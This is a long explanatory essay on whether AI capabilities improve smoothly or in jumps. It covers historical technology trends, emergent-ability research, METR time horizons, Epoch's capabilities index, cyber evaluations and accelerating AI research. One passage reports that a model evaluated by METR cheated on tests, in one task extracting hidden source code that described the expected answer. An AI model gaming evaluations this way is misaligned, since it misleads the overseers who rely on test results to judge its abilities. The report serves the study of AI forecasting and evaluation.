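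An online post, *a prior for technological discontinuities*, tried to avoid the selection problem by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list that wasn't compiled with jumps in mind. It classed 12 of them as having had a big jump, based mostly on Wikipedia articles. The post's guess is that a third of those would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which gives 4 in 50, or 8%. An AI Impacts researcher replied that the group had already studied seven of those 12 and had found a jump in three. Seven is a small sample, but it suggests that the post was right to reduce its count of 12.

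Neither figure transfers easily to AI, because measuring jumps in years makes them look small when the earlier trend was fast. If AI's time horizon is one hour and doubles every 207 days, it would have to jump overnight to about 200,000 hours, or roughly a century of full-time work, to get ten years ahead of its trend. The overnight jump from one-hour to eight-hour tasks that made the three-year safeguard late equals only 1.7 years of progress at that rate, so AI Impacts would not have counted it.

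A commenter on *a prior for technological discontinuities* made a similar calculation about money. If a government had secretly spent $1 trillion on an AI project when the largest known projects cost about $100 million, that ten-thousandfold jump would have been slightly less than four years ahead of the trend, because spending on computing power was growing so fast.

Neither of the two AI trends in the study had a jump of ten years, but this is only weak evidence that AI progress is gradual. Chess programs improved so smoothly from 1984 to 2018 that a point four years ahead of the trend stands out on the graph. The other trend was the error rate in ImageNet, an annual competition to label images. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet mislabeled 16.4% of the images, while every other entrant in the competition's first three years mislabeled at least 25%. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on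 historic trends in image recognition* compares AlexNet's result with only two years of earlier results, which is hardly long enough to establish a trend.

Some abilities have no earlier trend. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* excludes cases where a measure goes from zero to a positive number, since any first step from zero, even the first scooter of a new brand, would count as infinitely many years early. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work.) The exclusion is necessary, but it also leaves out the first time an AI does something dangerous that no AI could do before.

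People also disagree about whether past technologies such as bridges and explosives are a useful guide to AI. In the discussion of *observed patterns around major technological advancements*, one commenter argued that nobody has any experience of developing AGI, so people can pick whichever past technology supports the conclusion they want. Another thought it wild to refuse to learn anything from history. The first commenter has a point about single analogies, which AI Impacts partly addresses by counting many cases. But counting cases still can't show what happens when a technology does the research that improves it, because none of the 38 trends involved a technology that could do so.

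A technology can improve smoothly and still surprise the people it affects. A commenter on *a prior for technological discontinuities* asked whether progress in large ships was continuous for the Aztecs. European shipbuilders had improved their vessels over generations, but the Aztecs saw none of this until the ships arrived. Similarly, a few researchers may watch an AI's test scores climb for years, while a minister or the staff of a hospital with outdated software first learn of the ability when somebody uses it. Preparation therefore depends on who is watching the trend and whether they understand what it will lead to.

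### Google DeepMind's case for approximate continuity

Google DeepMind's plan for making advanced AI safe depends on AI capabilities not making large jumps. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) calls this assumption "approximate continuity", meaning that general AI capabilities rise fairly smoothly and predictably as developers add computing power, data and research effort.

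This assumption doesn't imply any particular dates. If AI takes over AI research, research effort could multiply within months, and capabilities could rise just as fast without violating the assumption. Shah and colleagues consider such a feedback loop plausible and think it could leave people very little time to react. They propose having AI speed up safety research too.

They conclude from approximate continuity that developers can test safeguards on each generation of AI and discover mistaken assumptions as capabilities grow. Developers can also focus on the abilities they foresee over the next few increases in scale, and leave more speculative dangers until there is better evidence. This plan would probably fail if a chatbot could turn in a single step into a system that made all human work obsolete, because developers would almost certainly have overlooked something important.

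Shah and colleagues can accept some surprises, as long as they are rare enough to handle with reasonable effort and neither too large nor too general. A surprise is too large if a model goes in one step from being unable to do a task to doing it reliably. They worry less about smaller jumps because the harms they have in mind require carrying out complex plans reliably. But reliability on a long plan can improve abruptly, as it did on the 50-step task.

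They also expect that a jump in one narrow ability would do limited damage, because the model's other weaknesses would hold it back. This is reasonable if the model has to carry out a whole plan alone, but less reassuring if a criminal can supply the missing skills, as in Jones's hacking example.

The idea of a threshold in usefulness goes back at least to 1959. Shah and colleagues quote I. J. Good's suggestion that no mechanical brain would be really useful until it was close to a critical size, and that people would then go very quickly from having no very good machine to having a great many. Good may be right about usefulness even if approximate continuity holds for capabilities.

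The historical record can't be used to settle whether approximate continuity is true, because AI Impacts measured progress over time, not relative to the resources people put in. Some of the jumps it found may have come partly from jumps in spending. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, presumably far more than anyone had spent on explosives research before. A government could watch for a similar surge in AI spending by tracking purchases of computing hardware, but this wouldn't detect a discovery that made existing hardware far more useful.

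### Continuous but very fast

In a 2018 essay, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even this kind of gradual change could be fast. Doubling in four years means growing by about 19% a year, while at 3% a year, closer to the usual rate, doubling takes more than 23 years.

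Christiano expected this mainly because he thought that before anyone built an extremely useful AI, someone would probably build a slightly worse one, and people would already be using it to make money. AI would then affect the economy before the most powerful systems arrived. That would give some warning, but not necessarily enough. If officials needed to see two years of extraordinary growth before they started on a safeguard that took three years to build, it would be ready a year after the four-year doubling ended.

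Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for decades that advanced AI could kill everyone, debated this with Christiano in writing in 2021. He doubted the economy would give even that much warning, because regulation and slow institutions could keep AI out of most industries until it was already dangerous. He also gave more weight than Christiano did to thresholds like the one in a nuclear chain reaction, which dies out if each split atom causes an average of 0.99 further splits but grows until something stops it if the average is 1.01.

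The two men therefore disagreed partly about what to watch. Christiano's argument is strong for any ability that companies can sell, because they have strong reason to use it early. It is weaker for AI that a laboratory uses mainly for its own research, because large gains there might hardly affect world output at first. Sarma and colleagues recommend tracking several indicators in real time, including the length of tasks AI can complete and how much it helps researchers. They want monitoring that can detect jumps as well as project trends, and they warn that annual assessments would be too slow if transformative AI arrived in the late 2020s.

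## Whether abilities appear suddenly as models are trained and scaled

AI researchers can check whether abilities appear suddenly by training models of several sizes in much the same way, giving each one the same test and seeing whether the scores rise smoothly. This is closer to a repeatable experiment than historians can get, since they can't rerun the 1940s to see whether the atomic bomb would jump ahead of its trend again.

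A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word), and its loss measures how badly it predicts. Loss falls along a smooth, regular curve as developers add computing power, and this pattern holds over a more than ten-million-fold range. Since 2022, researchers have argued about whether particular abilities that people care about, such as arithmetic, improve as smoothly as the loss or appear suddenly at a certain model size.

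### Flat lines and sudden rises

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. As model size increases, scores stay near random guessing up to some size and then rise well above that level. The paper collected cases from earlier tests of five model families: OpenAI's GPT-3, Google's LaMDA and PaLM, and DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla. In most of these tests, the prompt contained a few solved examples and then a new question, and the model had no special training for the task.

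The table lists some of the thresholds they reported. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, so their count is a rough measure of its size.

| Ability | Model family | Parameters when it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion |
| Adding and subtracting four- and five-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion |
| Exam questions in 57 subjects (the MMLU test) | GPT-3 | 175 billion |
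| Answering questions truthfully (TruthfulQA) | Gopher | 280 billion |
| Recognizing what a word means in context (WiC) | PaLM | 540 billion |

The last row gives reason for caution when explaining why AI can't do something. GPT-3 did no better than guessing on WiC, even at its largest size. Its developers suggested that its design or training objective might be the cause, and proposed trying a different design. PaLM later passed the test with the same basic design and more computing power.

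The size at which an ability appears varies between models. LaMDA needed 68 billion parameters for arithmetic that GPT-3 managed with 13 billion. A 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM also did better than chance on 14 tasks where much larger versions of LaMDA and GPT-3 had not, perhaps because Google had trained it on better data. Better training may therefore produce a dangerous ability in a model of a size that had seemed too small for it.

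A jump can also look sudden because the models tested are far apart in size. PaLM came in sizes of 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, and the jump on WiC happened somewhere between the last two, a step that took about ten times as much computing power. If the computing power of the largest models quadrupled every year, a tenfold increase would take about 20 months.

### One addition problem and two ways to score it

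*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that many of these sudden jumps in ability came from the way researchers scored the answers. For example, if a model is asked to add 7,358 and 4,926 and answers 12,294 instead of 12,284, it has four of the five digits right. Under an all-or-nothing score it gets zero, the same as a model that gets every digit wrong.

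Treat each digit as one token. If a model's loss on each digit is ℓ, the chance that it gets a digit right is e^(−ℓ). If errors on different digits are independent, the chance that it gets all L digits right is e^(−Lℓ). (They aren't quite independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge.) Suppose, with invented figures, that each model is ten times larger than the last and has half the loss:

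| Relative size | Loss per digit | Each digit right | Average wrong digits out of five | Whole answer right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 20% | 4.0 | 0.03% |
| 10 | 0.8 | 45% | 2.8 | 2% |
| 100 | 0.4 | 67% | 1.6 | 14% |
| 1,000 | 0.2 | 82% | 0.9 | 37% |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 90% | 0.5 | 61% |

The number of wrong digits falls steadily from the start. The last column, like the chained steps earlier, stays near zero and then climbs.

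Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on four GPT-3 models, which had to add four-digit numbers and multiply two-digit ones. The models seemed to acquire arithmetic abruptly when an answer counted only if it was entirely correct. When the researchers scored the same answers by how many tokens they would have to add, delete or replace to correct each one, the models improved smoothly with size.

Schaeffer and colleagues also found that some of the flat line came from using too few questions. The smallest model in the table gets about one answer in 3,000 right, so it would score zero on a 100-question test 97% of the time. When they generated more questions, even the smallest GPT-3 model did better than chance.

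They also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests that had supplied many of the reported jumps. Over 92% of those jumps appeared under just two scores, one that requires an exact match and one that gives credit only if the model rates the correct option as most likely. That share doesn't by itself show that the scores caused the jumps, because it would also be high if BIG-Bench used those two scores for most of its tasks. Stronger evidence is that LaMDA's jumps on some multiple-choice tasks disappeared when they used a score that took the model's confidence into account. They also created a jump in an image network's results by counting the network as successful only when its error fell below a strict cutoff.

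Chance may explain some of the remaining cases. At least 220 tasks, about 40 scores and about 10 model families give roughly 88,000 combinations in which to find a striking graph. Schaeffer and colleagues put the total at about a million, but their figures don't multiply to that. They claimed that some reported emergent abilities were artifacts, not that language models can't have such abilities.

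### When partial credit is worth having

An example in Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* makes partial credit seem reasonable. If the question is 100 + 278, 376 is surely a better answer than −9.34. In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei argues that someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants only 38, and that any rule for crediting near misses is arbitrary. He has a point, since counting wrong digits gives 376 and 978 the same score, although one is off by 2 and the other by 600.

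Boaz Barak, a computer scientist, made a related argument in Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023). He compared a model to an athlete learning to clear a one-meter hurdle. The height the athlete can jump rises gradually with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. Barak thought many real tasks, especially those that require reasoning, are like the hurdle, because one wrong step can ruin everything after it.

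The right score therefore depends on its purpose. If a criminal must get every step of a break-in right, whole-task success is the better measure of whether the danger has arrived. A score that gives partial credit is more useful for anticipating the danger, since it can rise for years while complete success stays near zero. On this reading, Schaeffer and colleagues showed that a better test might give warning of some thresholds, not that thresholds are harmless.

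The choice of metric also can't explain every jump. Wei gave the example of transliterating from the phonetic alphabet, where even the loss curve bends abruptly at a certain model size. Alex Tamkin of Anthropic told Quanta that some jumps remain on single-step tasks and with continuous scores.

### Predicting an ability before it appears

A smooth curve is easy to find after a model has acquired an ability. Wei and colleagues had already found in 2022 that loss on six BIG-Bench tasks was improving while the ordinary scores were still flat, but they could not tell from the curves when the scores would rise. In his later reply, Wei described two extremes: developers could predict some of GPT-4's losses from far smaller models, while other behaviors were unpredictable even from models with half the computing power.

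Addition should be one of the easier abilities to predict. The smallest model in the table would get about 34 of 100,000 problems right. The fifth root of that success rate is about 20%, which is the model's accuracy on each digit. A researcher could repeat this calculation for the next model or two, extend the trend, and predict roughly when models would start getting whole answers right.

This method requires a task that breaks into parts of known difficulty, but people often don't know what the parts of a hard task are until they solve it. Barak concluded that even if we could predict a new model's loss exactly, we might not know which tasks it could do that a model with a tenth of the training couldn't.

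In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) plotted abilities against loss instead of model size. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same English and Chinese text, saved copies during training and tested them on 12 sets of questions. Models with the same loss got about the same scores, whatever their size.

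On eight of the 12 sets, scores improved as soon as loss began to fall. On the other four, which were exams and math word problems in each language, all three models scored at chance until their loss reached about 2.2, then improved gradually. That loss is only a threshold where gradual improvement begins, although Du and colleagues call it a "tipping point".

The bend in the results on the two exam sets remained when Du and colleagues changed the metric, which is evidence against the idea that scoring explains everything. One metric they tried was the Brier score, which penalizes a model for the gap between its stated probabilities and the truth, so lower is better. A model that picks one of four options at random and is completely sure of it averages 1.5, while a model that gives each option 25% gets 0.75. A model can therefore halve its Brier score by becoming less overconfident, even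 if it still has no idea of the answer. Du and colleagues saw some improvement of this kind before the threshold, but the scores were no better than the 0.75 a model gets by giving every option equal probability. The same effect might explain part of the smooth progress that Schaeffer and colleagues found in LaMDA.

A known loss threshold can serve as a forecast. Du and colleagues use a standard formula for the loss of a model with N parameters, trained on a fixed amount of text:

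loss = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α

Here L∞ is the loss that remains however large the model is, and N₀ and α are constants fitted to data. If an ability appears when loss falls to η, it appears at model size N = N₀ × (η − L∞)^(−1/α). With invented values of 1.7 for L∞ and 0.3 for α, a threshold of 2.2 corresponds to a model of about 10N₀, and a threshold of 2.1 to one of about 21N₀. In this example, an error of 0.1 in the threshold changes the predicted model size by about a factor of two.

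The larger difficulty is finding η. Du and colleagues could locate it because some of their models had already passed it, and losses can't be compared directly between models trained on different text. A developer could use this method to predict when a new, cheaper model will match an old one. The method is much less useful for predicting when a dangerous ability will first appear, even though that is where a forecast would be most valuable.

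### The luck of a training run

All of these graphs are based on a small number of models, usually one at each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained the same model many times, each time with a different random seed, which sets the model's starting numbers and the order in which it sees its data.

In one experiment, researchers trained small models hundreds of times to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many model sizes, the runs either mostly failed or did well, with few in between. As the models grew, the share of successful runs rose fairly gradually. A researcher who followed one random seed across model sizes could see either a smooth improvement or a sudden jump, depending on the seed.

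Companies with the same technology could get different results by chance. Suppose 30% of training runs succeed at one model size and 60% at the next, and a company trains one model of each size. There is a 42% chance that only the large model succeeds, which would look like an emergent ability. There is a 28% chance that both fail, an 18% chance that both succeed and a 12% chance that only the small one succeeds.

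Zhao and colleagues found similar groups in a real language model, the half-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. They replaced its last layer with random numbers and retrained it 80 times on news articles mixed with MMLU questions. When 5% of the mix was MMLU, nearly all the copies scored close to zero because they did not give valid multiple-choice answers. At 10%, the copies split into a group near zero and a group at or above 25%, the score expected from guessing. When MMLU made up more than 20% of the mix, every copy scored about 25% or more. The two groups at 10% also appeared when the researchers measured loss instead of accuracy, so the choice of metric had not created them.

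This is good evidence that some jumps are real for an individual model even when the odds of success change smoothly. It doesn't show how often that happens in frontier models. Retraining a damaged model takes less compute than training 80 new ones, but it is only a substitute, and "success" here meant little more than answering in the right format.

The same results suggest that companies could get earlier warning of an ability by training several models of the same size. In the addition experiment, a few runs succeeded at much smaller sizes than most did. If an ability appears in 10% of runs at some size, a company that trains one model of that size has a 10% chance of seeing it, and training 20 raises the chance of seeing it at least once to 88%. Training that many is affordable for small models but prohibitively expensive for the largest.

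### Grokking

An ability can also appear late in the training of a single model. Alethea Power and colleagues reported an extreme example in 2022, which they called grokking. They trained a network on division in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. On a seven-hour clock, for instance, 3 divided by 5 is 2, because 2 × 5 = 10, which wraps around to 3. The network learned its training examples perfectly but did badly on problems it had not seen. Much later, its accuracy on the unseen problems rose sharply to 100%.

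Anyone who had stopped the training early would have concluded that the network could only memorize. Neel Nanda and colleagues later studied a network that grokked and found internal measures of its progress before the jump. On Windows on Theory, Barak describes a similar result of his own for a task called parity. The network receives a string of ones and zeros and must output whether the number of ones in certain positions is odd. It has to learn which positions count. Its error dropped abruptly, but its weights on the relevant positions had been growing gradually.

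Developers could in principle use such measures as an early warning, but they would need to know which weights to watch. Barak and his coauthors knew because they had set the puzzle, but nobody knows which weights matter for designing a pathogen. Grokking also happens after a network has fitted its training examples very closely, and Du and colleagues point out that large language models usually haven't come close to fitting all their text. They add that a model could still have fitted one pattern within that text, such as addition, so grokking on a narrow skill remains possible.

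### Asking for the steps

Sometimes a model already has an ability but needs a better prompt to use it, as in the overhangs described earlier. The clearest measured case is chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. Until someone tried this, researchers had thought that language models could not solve the kind of math word problems in Du and colleagues' tests.

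The technique works only in models above a certain size. Wei and colleagues report that it began to help LaMDA with math word problems at 68 billion parameters. Smaller models did worse with it than when they answered directly, which Wei and colleagues attribute to incoherent reasoning. A safety team that tried the technique on a small model would have concluded that it was useless.

The threshold also depended on the task and on training. A version of LaMDA with 40 million parameters benefited from writing out its steps on eight-digit addition, after researchers had trained it to do so. That model was about 1,700 times smaller than the one that first benefited on word problems.

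GPT-3 came out in 2020. In 2022, Takeshi Kojima and colleagues reported that its largest version could reason step by step without worked examples in the prompt. OpenAI had released further-trained versions of GPT-3 by then, so some of the two-year delay may not have been overhang.

### From small models to frontier systems

Small models are useful for studying how an ability can appear, because researchers can repeat experiments on them, inspect their internals and change one thing at a time, but they are a poor guide to when the ability will appear in a large model. For example, training models to follow instructions at first worsened the performance of those with 8 billion parameters or fewer and helped only at around 68 billion. Within a year, other teams had made it work at 11 billion parameters, and then at 1.3 billion.

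Shah and colleagues assume "approximate continuity" in general capability, so results on a single task are only indirect evidence about that assumption. MMLU averages 57 subjects, so a jump there looks like a bigger problem for their plan. Zhao and colleagues attribute the abrupt rise on MMLU to models learning the multiple-choice format. If they are right, models had been gaining knowledge of law and biology gradually, and their scores jumped when they learned the one small skill they needed to show it. That would be consistent with the assumption, but people who relied on the test scores could still be surprised, because a narrow jump can have broad effects if it unlocks abilities that a model already has.

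Most of these experiments also concern a model's initial training. Bengio and colleagues note that improvements increasingly come from techniques developers apply afterwards, such as refining a model for particular tasks. A threshold in the loss from initial training may be of little use for predicting what those techniques will add.

Researchers have not settled the dispute. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, treats unpredictability as inherent in emergent abilities, while a textbook chapter in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes their suddenness as contested. Others doubt that the abilities are new. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes Lu and colleagues, who attribute them to memory, knowledge of language and learning from examples in the prompt. That may explain where an ability comes from, but it wouldn't help a developer predict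 which model would have it first.

Bengio and colleagues describe current capabilities as "jagged". The best systems answer expert-level science questions but can fail to count the objects in a picture. A developer therefore can't predict which ability will come next from an average score or a list of what models still get wrong. Gusev and Bernal Neira write that a limitation measured on one model is evidence about that model on that date. They recommend repeating failed experiments as new models arrive, which would have caught the change on WiC as soon as PaLM was available to test.

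## What measurements of frontier models show from 2023 to 2026

Several organizations now give the same tests to successive frontier models, the most capable models of their time. With more than three years of results, researchers can check whether progress has been steady, has accelerated or has jumped. On a graph where each step up the vertical axis multiplies the value by the same amount, steady exponential progress makes a straight line. An acceleration bends the line upward, while a jump moves it higher without changing its slope. One surprisingly good model could be the start of either, so researchers usually need results from several later models to tell which.

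### How METR builds a time horizon

To measure a time horizon, METR first pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it relies on experts' estimates instead. An AI agent then tries each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and β sets how quickly p falls as t increases. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon.

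Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, for example, had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. These figures imply a β of about 0.6 and a success rate of roughly 30% on 20-hour tasks. Because success falls so slowly with task length, small errors in the measured success rate can change the estimated horizon a lot. If a few faulty tasks raised the success rate at around five hours from 50% to 55%, the 50% horizon would rise to almost seven hours.

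A two-hour horizon refers to the time a new hire or a freelancer would need for a task, not the time the AI spends on it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Someone who already knew the project might also need much less than two hours.

### From four minutes to a working week

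The first five estimates in the table come from January 2026, when METR (2026) released an enlarged set of 228 tasks called Time Horizon 1.1. In March, METR corrected a statistical mistake, and the correction lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%.

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours |
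| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | at least 16 hours | beyond METR's reliable range |

Between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the horizon doubled about every 174 days. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, it doubled about every 113 days. METR found the same pattern when it fitted trends to more models, using both the old set of tasks and the new one:

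| Period | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days (with old estimates for the earliest models) |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

A doubling every 196 days multiplies the horizon by about 3.6 in a year, while a doubling every 89 days multiplies it by about 17. Part of the difference comes from the choice of tasks. On the new set, METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. Lower estimates for the older models and a higher one for the newer model make the trend steeper, although the models had not changed. But the doubling time had already shortened on the old tasks, so the new tasks didn't create the acceleration.

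METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), published in November 2026, gives results from harder tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that models such as GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of tasks models could finish was doubling about every 3.6 months.

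Those second-hand figures fit the earlier ones well. If GPT-5 could do 3.6-hour tasks in August 2025 and Astra could do 40-hour tasks in September 2026, the horizon doubled about every 112 days, or 3.7 months. This comparison is rough because the tasks changed. Starting from GPT-5, doubling every 131 days would give Astra a horizon of 28 hours, and doubling every 89 days would give it about 75. Astra's 40 hours falls between the two, so there is no sign of a jump.

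### Why METR distrusts values above 16 hours

METR can estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time only if the model fails enough of the test tasks. By early 2026, the best models could do most of them. Time Horizon 1.1 has 31 tasks that take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those. So when METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with this set of tasks.

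The measurements were already imprecise in February, when Claude Opus 4.6 came out. It had more than double the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, released about two and a half months earlier. At a doubling every 131 days, going from five hours to 12 should have taken about five and a half months, so the new model seemed to be three months early. But the interval around its estimated horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Although she works at METR, Ajeya Cotra (2026) said in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that she didn't take the specific number literally. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, concluded that the apparent acceleration of those months might be only a statistical artifact.

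In its June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR found that the model's time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated attempts to exploit the tests. The model had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had evaluated with its usual setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR (2026) also noted that its prompts could affect how often a model cheats, so a high rate isn't due to the model alone.

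Errors in METR's estimates of how long tasks take people affect the trend less than the individual time horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertain times and for people who tried a task and failed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If every task takes half as long as METR estimates, every horizon halves but the slope stays the same. The slope would change if METR had used more skilled people on the harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler could not check whether it had.

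A factor of 2.3 is about 1.2 doublings, so at the recent pace it changes a forecast of when AI will reach a threshold by only a little over four months.

### Epoch's index and a test for a jump

The research group Epoch AI avoids dependence on one set of tasks by combining many benchmarks, or standard tests, into its Capabilities Index. Each model gets an ability, C, and each benchmark gets a difficulty, D, and a steepness, a. The predicted score is

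score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Epoch chooses the values that best match all the actual scores at once. Models don't all have to take the same tests, because benchmarks can link them in much the same way that common opponents let us rank chess players who have never met. The zero and the unit of the index are arbitrary, so only differences between index scores are meaningful.

On this index, GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023, o1 scored 142.3 in December 2024, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. Epoch estimates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a model released about 13 months after GPT-5, as Astra was, would score about 165. Astra scored 2 points more, which is equivalent to about seven weeks of progress.

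Seven weeks is too little to count as a jump. If the true rate is 15 points a year, as Epoch estimated on another occasion, the lead shrinks to about three weeks. Epoch's scores also change slightly when it recalculates the index. For example, o1's score rose from 142.3 to 142.7 in a later edition. The standard AI Impacts used for past technologies was a lead of ten years over the trend, and Astra would have needed a score of about 305 to meet it.

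Claude Mythos Preview looked like a bigger jump over Anthropic's previous model than over the frontier trend. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* gives approximate scores, read off a graph, of 153 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 161 for Mythos Preview two months later. At 14 points a year, that gain of 8 points should take almost seven months. At the same rate, the best score from any company should have risen from GPT-5's 150 to about 159 by April 2026. Mythos Preview was therefore only about six weeks ahead of the frontier trend, assuming that the graph and Epoch's series use the same scale.

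In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd suggested several explanations for the surge. It might be a fluke, or Anthropic might have caught up after lagging on Epoch's index. The company might also have trained with an unusually large amount of computing power, which would bring progress forward without speeding up later progress.

### Leaps on single benchmarks

Individual benchmarks can give a very different impression. ARC-AGI-3 tests how efficiently an AI learns to solve unfamiliar interactive puzzles. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September.

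Epoch's formula shows how a steady rise in ability can produce such a leap. If C rises by the same amount every month, the odds of success multiply by the same factor every month, where the odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Suppose a model starts at 0.5% and its odds triple each month:

| Month | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
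| Score | 0.5% | 1.5% | 4% | 12% | 29% | 55% | 79% | 92% | 97% |

On this curve, the score barely moves for two months, gains 50 points between the fourth month and the sixth, and then levels off as it nears 100%. The actual scores fit the curve quite well, with 30% after about four months and 62.7% between the fifth month and the sixth. The fit is weak evidence because there are only three scores and tripling is the rate that fits them best. Still, it shows that the rise from 0.5% to 62.7% could have happened without a jump in ability. No one can say how many years ahead of its trend Astra was on this test, because the test had no history before March.

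A benchmark of this kind is informative only while models are on the steep part of its curve. Below that part, a large gain in ability barely changes the score, and above it the benchmark is saturated, meaning that the best models score too high for it to distinguish them. Epoch can keep measuring progress as individual benchmarks saturate because it combines tests of different difficulty.

The score also depends on the harness, the software that connects a model to a test. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the ARC Prize Foundation's neutral harness but 99.9% with one designed around OpenAI's own software. The model was the same in both cases, so the difference is the overhang described earlier. The foundation's president called Astra's performance "a meaningful step change", but the foundation doesn't regard a near-perfect score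 on its puzzles, which are closed worlds with fixed rules, as proof of general intelligence.

### Cyber tests in Britain

The strongest candidate for a real jump comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reports that two models from 2026 exceeded the institute's trend for how well models carry out cyber tasks by themselves. Two models are less likely than one to have exceeded the trend by luck. Epoch's index could miss a jump confined to hacking because it averages over many other skills.

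It is too early to call this a jump, though. Suppose, to use invented figures, that the length of the hacking tasks models can complete doubles every four months, and a new model completes tasks four times as long as the trend predicts. That model is eight months ahead of the trend. If later models stay at four times the old trend, there was a jump, but if they reach eight and then 16 times, progress has accelerated. Two models released within a few months of each other are not enough to tell which has happened.

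For the defenders of a bank or a hospital, the difference would matter mainly for what comes next. In both cases, anyone who had planned around the old trend would already have lost eight months. They would keep losing time only if progress had accelerated. (Real attacks are a separate matter, because a model that succeeds in a test may still face defenses that the test left out.)

### When progress sped up

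There is better evidence that progress has accelerated since 2024 than that it has jumped. Epoch AI compared different trends on four measures, using data from 2023 onward. Progress had clearly sped up on three: Epoch's own index, METR's time horizons and a collection of math tests.

The best fit across those three measures used separate straight lines for models trained to reason before answering and for other models. Reasoning models jumped once and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. AI Impacts noticed the same combination of a jump and faster improvement in older technologies. But Epoch found that several other accelerating curves also fitted each measure well, so it could not give a precise growth rate.

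There is also disagreement about whether progress sped up again after October 2025. METR spent more than two months at Anthropic, with access to internal data and to results from unreleased models. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR found that progress on Anthropic's own capability index had been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was sure that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. It attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI in research, but considered that share very uncertain.

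Including unreleased models makes a large difference to this result. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, TheZvi acknowledges that, based on public models alone, one could argue that there was a single step at Mythos Preview and no change in the rate. He thinks that argument fails once the internal models are included. If he is right, people inside the company could see an acceleration that looked like a single jump from outside.

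There are good reasons for caution about the figure of 1.9. METR warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the analysis properly.

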